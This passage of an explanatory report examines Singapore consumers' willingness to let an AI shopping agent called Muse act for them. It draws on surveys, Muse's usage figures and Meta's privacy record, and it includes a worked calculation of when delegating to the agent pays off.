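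### Surveys in Singapore

Global Payments surveyed more than 8,000 consumers in seven countries, or about 1,100 in Singapore if it divided them evenly. Worldpay, now part of Global Payments, surveyed 8,000 people in the same countries in 2025. Tech Edition's *Singapore consumers show growing interest in AI shopping companions* (2025) covered Worldpay's Singapore results.

Three other companies published Singapore figures in 2026. EY's *Autonomous AI is no longer theoretical as adoption grows* (2026) covered what 502 adults in Singapore had done in the previous six months. The polling company YouGov questioned 1,041 consumers online in March and April for Adyen's *Higher Spending Reshapes Singapore Retail, as 51% of Millennials Spend More* (2026). Adobe (2026) looked at how people feel about one AI agent dealing with another, which is how Muse works with Agoda.

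| What people had done or would accept | Share in Singapore | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Had used an AI assistant to help with shopping | 72% | Adyen |
| Were open to using an AI agent to shop | 59% | Global Payments, in Lianhe Zaobao |
| Would let AI buy for them now or within a year | 44% | Worldpay, in Tech Edition |
| Were comfortable with agents dealing with agents | 33% | Adobe |
| Had used an AI agent to shop | 23% | Global Payments, in Lianhe Zaobao |
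| Would leave buying decisions entirely to an agent | 15% | Global Payments, in Lianhe Zaobao |
| Had let AI manage banking tasks | 8% | EY |
| Had relied on an AI agent to buy something | 7% | EY |

Reported acceptance depends heavily on how the question is worded. Someone who asked a chatbot to compare two rice cookers could count towards the 72 per cent, but probably not towards the 7 per cent. Wording may also explain why Global Payments found three times as many agent shoppers as EY, since "using" an agent to shop might not include letting it pay.

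In the 2025 study, 15 per cent of Singapore respondents said they would never let an agent shop for them, according to Fintech News Singapore's *44% of Singaporeans Would Allow an AI Agent to Shop for Them*. A year later the figure was about 20 per cent. The difference doesn't show that opposition grew, because the 2025 study also let respondents say they would be open to the idea once they understood it, and 41 per cent did.

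All of these companies sell products or services to businesses that are adopting AI, such as payment processing, marketing software or advice. They benefit from signs of strong demand, so their low figures for full delegation are more convincing than their high figures for general openness.

All of these surveys were published before Muse launched in Singapore, and none appears to have included questions about it. Their reported results mostly concern shopping and banking rather than email.

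Research elsewhere has found similar reluctance. *Consumers not ready for AI to make purchases on their behalf* (Gibson, 2026) reports on a November survey by Signicat, a digital identity company. In the survey, 65 per cent of consumers welcomed AI help with tasks such as filling in forms, but 69 per cent were uncomfortable letting AI buy things for them.

People may say they trust an AI agent in general but not trust it to act without their approval. Hale (2026), in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent*, described Accenture research in which 74 per cent trusted a personal AI agent more than their best friend, but only one in 10 trusted agents to complete transactions without approval.

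People's willingness to delegate also depends on the task. In EY's survey, 44 per cent of Singapore respondents who hadn't yet used autonomous AI would let an assistant resolve a customer service problem without them, compared with 34 per cent globally. Only 20 per cent would let AI schedule medical appointments. Global Payments found that people around the world most often used agents to manage subscriptions, which involve regular, predictable payments. They were happy for an agent to monitor their finances or point out investments, but much less comfortable letting it act on what it found.

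### Ten million accounts

Muse has grown quickly in North America, which may seem to contradict this caution. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in about six weeks, and that a quarter of them, roughly 2.5 million, used Muse daily. Demand was high enough in the first week that Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits.

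However, 10 million is less than 3 per cent of the two countries' population. Muse could grow this quickly even if most people there would refuse to use it.

The research company Sensor Tower estimated that Meta devoted 39 per cent of its advertising spending to Muse in the first part of October, up from 23 per cent in September, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026). Seven-day retention in the United States was 30 per cent, so most people who tried Muse weren't using it a week later. Some may have been bored or had no errand for it that day, so the figure doesn't show that they distrusted it.

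These figures count the people who use Muse but don't measure how much access they give it. Someone who only asks about the weather counts the same as someone who has linked an inbox, a calendar and a bank. Some users may not give Muse any instructions in a given week. According to internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, more than 3 million people prompted it at least once a week, out of more than 4 million who used it in some way.

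According to Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* ("Muse AI already has more than 10 million users"), Zuckerberg said on the earnings call that linking email and calendars was a popular use of Muse, and he took this as a sign that people trusted its security. He also said that Plaid, a company that connects apps to bank accounts, had never seen so much activity through its connector on any other service. A sizeable group has therefore probably given Muse access to sensitive accounts, though neither remark shows how large it is.

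Zuckerberg's conclusion about trust is weaker, because some people may link an inbox to Muse despite their doubts, since it can do little with email tasks otherwise. Others may not know what they have allowed. A Meta employee in Paul's investigation, for example, was surprised that Muse could read her Signal messages.

Meta could settle much of this by publishing what share of users link an inbox, how many of them choose read-only permission, and how many disconnect the inbox within a month. Its October figures came out a week before the Singapore launch, so they include no users from that market.

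### Reasons for refusing

People can refuse to delegate because they distrust the software, distrust the company behind it, or want to make the decision themselves. Surveys often mix these reasons together, but each reason calls for a different remedy. For example, a more accurate model won't reassure someone who distrusts Meta.

In EY's survey, 76 per cent of Singapore respondents worried about someone hacking an AI system, 71 per cent about organisations failing to hold themselves accountable for harmful uses of AI, and 70 per cent about organisations failing to protect their data. At least 47 per cent must have had both of the first two worries, since those shares add up to 147 per cent. But worry alone doesn't predict refusal. Singapore respondents were more worried than the global average on all three points, yet almost as likely as respondents globally to have used AI that acted for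 them.

Global Payments found that 57 per cent of Singapore consumers worried about payment security, the most common concern. Half worried about privacy and the use of their data, and 44 per cent worried that AI would make the wrong choice. More than 80 per cent thought it essential that nobody, including an agent, could see their card or bank details.

Muse meets that last demand, but hiding the card does little to stop Muse from making wrong choices, which fewer people worry about. Consumers who learn that Muse can't see their card may therefore feel safer than they are.

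Experiments are better than surveys at isolating the wish to keep a decision. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014), Bartling, Fehr and Herz let participants either keep control of a decision that affected their earnings or delegate it to another person. Participants later valued the gambles that each choice had produced, with control no longer at stake. On average, they had given up control only when the gamble from delegating was worth more to them than the gamble from deciding themselves, so they were in effect willing to accept a less valuable gamble to keep the decision.

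The delegate in that experiment was a person, so the effect may be larger or smaller for software. But the experiment shows that people can have a reason to refuse even a competent and honest agent. For example, someone who likes choosing a hotel would enjoy the holiday less if Muse chose it for them.

A little control can also make people more willing to use an imperfect system. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid participants for accurate forecasts of students' test scores. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. They chose the model considerably more often if they could adjust its forecasts, even when they could change them only slightly.

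This fits the 65 per cent in Singapore who want to approve each purchase. Phil Pomford, who runs Global Payments' enterprise business in Asia-Pacific, said the problem was design rather than a fundamental lack of trust. He is probably right about that group, but a better approval screen is unlikely to win over the one-fifth who would refuse anyway. The experiment also suggests that a little control may make everyone else comfortable without making them much safer.

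People who want a human involved do not necessarily want to decide alone. HSBC (2026) published a survey of more than 600 affluent investors in Singapore, 76 per cent of whom used AI for finance and investment. They still looked to human advisers to check the AI's output before making a decision. HSBC employs such advisers, so it has an interest in this finding. But the investors' willingness to rely on someone else's judgement suggests that they doubted the software.

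### Meta's privacy record

Distrust of Meta was obvious on the day of the American launch. NDTV (2026) collected posts on X from people who mocked Zuckerberg for talking about privacy or predicted that Muse would soon be full of targeted advertisements, though others were excited to try it. These few posts don't show how common either view is, but Meta's record gives the critics some support.

In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced that Facebook, now called Meta, would pay a $5 billion penalty. The FTC alleged that Facebook had broken a 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their information. Even when people limited their posts to friends, Facebook could still share their data with apps that those friends used. Facebook had also asked for phone numbers for a security feature without disclosing that it would use them for advertising.

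Both practices are relevant to Muse. A friend's app exposed people who had never installed it, much as a relative's linked inbox can today. The phone numbers show that a company can collect information for one purpose and then use it for another. Facebook estimated in 2018 that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data through one such app, might have received information about some 65,000 users in Singapore.

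Meta has since received other penalties, including a €1.2 billion fine from Ireland's Data Protection Commission in 2023 for transferring European users' data to the United States in breach of EU law. That case was about legal safeguards for transfers, so it is weaker evidence that Meta would misuse an inbox.

Meta's August 2026 settlement is weak evidence about privacy because it concerned the effects of social media on teenagers' mental health (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Meta agreed to pay 48 American states $18 billion and recorded a related charge of $9.89 billion in the third quarter. Reports that cite different figures may therefore be describing the same agreement. Companies don't always record a whole settlement in one quarter, for instance if they have already set some of the money aside.

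The timing could still have affected how people saw Muse. On 26 August, Meta held a call with analysts about the agreement, according to its *Update on Agreement with Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026). It launched Muse 13 days later. A parent who already thought Meta had put profit ahead of teenagers' wellbeing might reasonably hesitate to share the family calendar with it.

Users can't easily check Meta's promises about Muse, so it makes sense for them to consider the company's record. Its past violations don't prove that it will break those promises, and the 2019 settlement put its privacy practices under closer outside scrutiny.

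Meta's revenue plans are another reason for caution. Osmonbekov reported that the company intends to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale. If some sellers pay higher fees than others, Meta will earn more when Muse recommends those sellers, though this doesn't mean it will let fees influence the recommendations. More than half of Singapore consumers in the Global Payments survey wanted agents to explain the basis of their suggestions, including by clearly labelling sponsored ones. Meta could do this by showing the fee beside each recommendation.

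### When delegation pays

A simple calculation shows why refusing can be sensible even if an agent rarely makes mistakes. The figures here are invented. Suppose Muse saves a user S$10 worth of time on an errand, and a serious error costs S$2,000. If the chance of an error is *p*, delegation pays on average only when:

*p* × S$2,000 < S$10

The chance of an error must therefore be below 0.5 per cent, or one in 200 errands. Here, even an agent that succeeds 99 per cent of the time would cost the user S$20 in expected losses for every S$10 it saved.

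Approval can change this considerably. Suppose careful checking takes S$2 worth of the user's time and catches 80 per cent of errors, while tapping "approve" by reflex takes 50 cents' worth and catches 10 per cent. With read-only permission, Muse finds the options and the user makes the booking. This saves less time, but an error might cost only S$50, for example if the user ends up with a slightly worse hotel.

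| Arrangement | Value of time saved | Average loss per error by Muse | Delegation pays if errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse acts alone | S$10 | S$2,000 | 0.5% |
| User checks carefully | S$8 | S$400 | 2% |
| User approves reflexively | S$9.50 | S$1,800 | 0.53% |
| Muse has read-only permission | S$4 | S$50 | 8% |

Users who approve actions carefully can tolerate four times as many errors, while approving by reflex makes almost no difference. Read-only permission does best in this example, but the calculation leaves out privacy. If a leak cost S$2,000, a 0.2 per cent chance of a leak on each errand would cancel the S$4 benefit.

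The acceptable error rate also depends on the task. If the time saved is worth S$10, letting Muse act alone makes sense at an error rate of up to 4 per cent when a mistake would waste S$250, and up to 33 per cent when it would waste a S$30 restaurant deposit. The same person could reasonably let Muse book dinner but not a flight. Someone who finds forms exhausting because of a disability might value the time saved at far more than S$10 and accept a higher risk.

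Users will find it hard to know which side of the limit they are on. An agent with a 2 per cent error rate would complete 20 errands in a row without error about two-thirds of the time, so a run of that length offers little reassurance. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.5 per cent, a user would need to see about 600 similar errands in a row without a serious error, which would take about 10 months at two a day.
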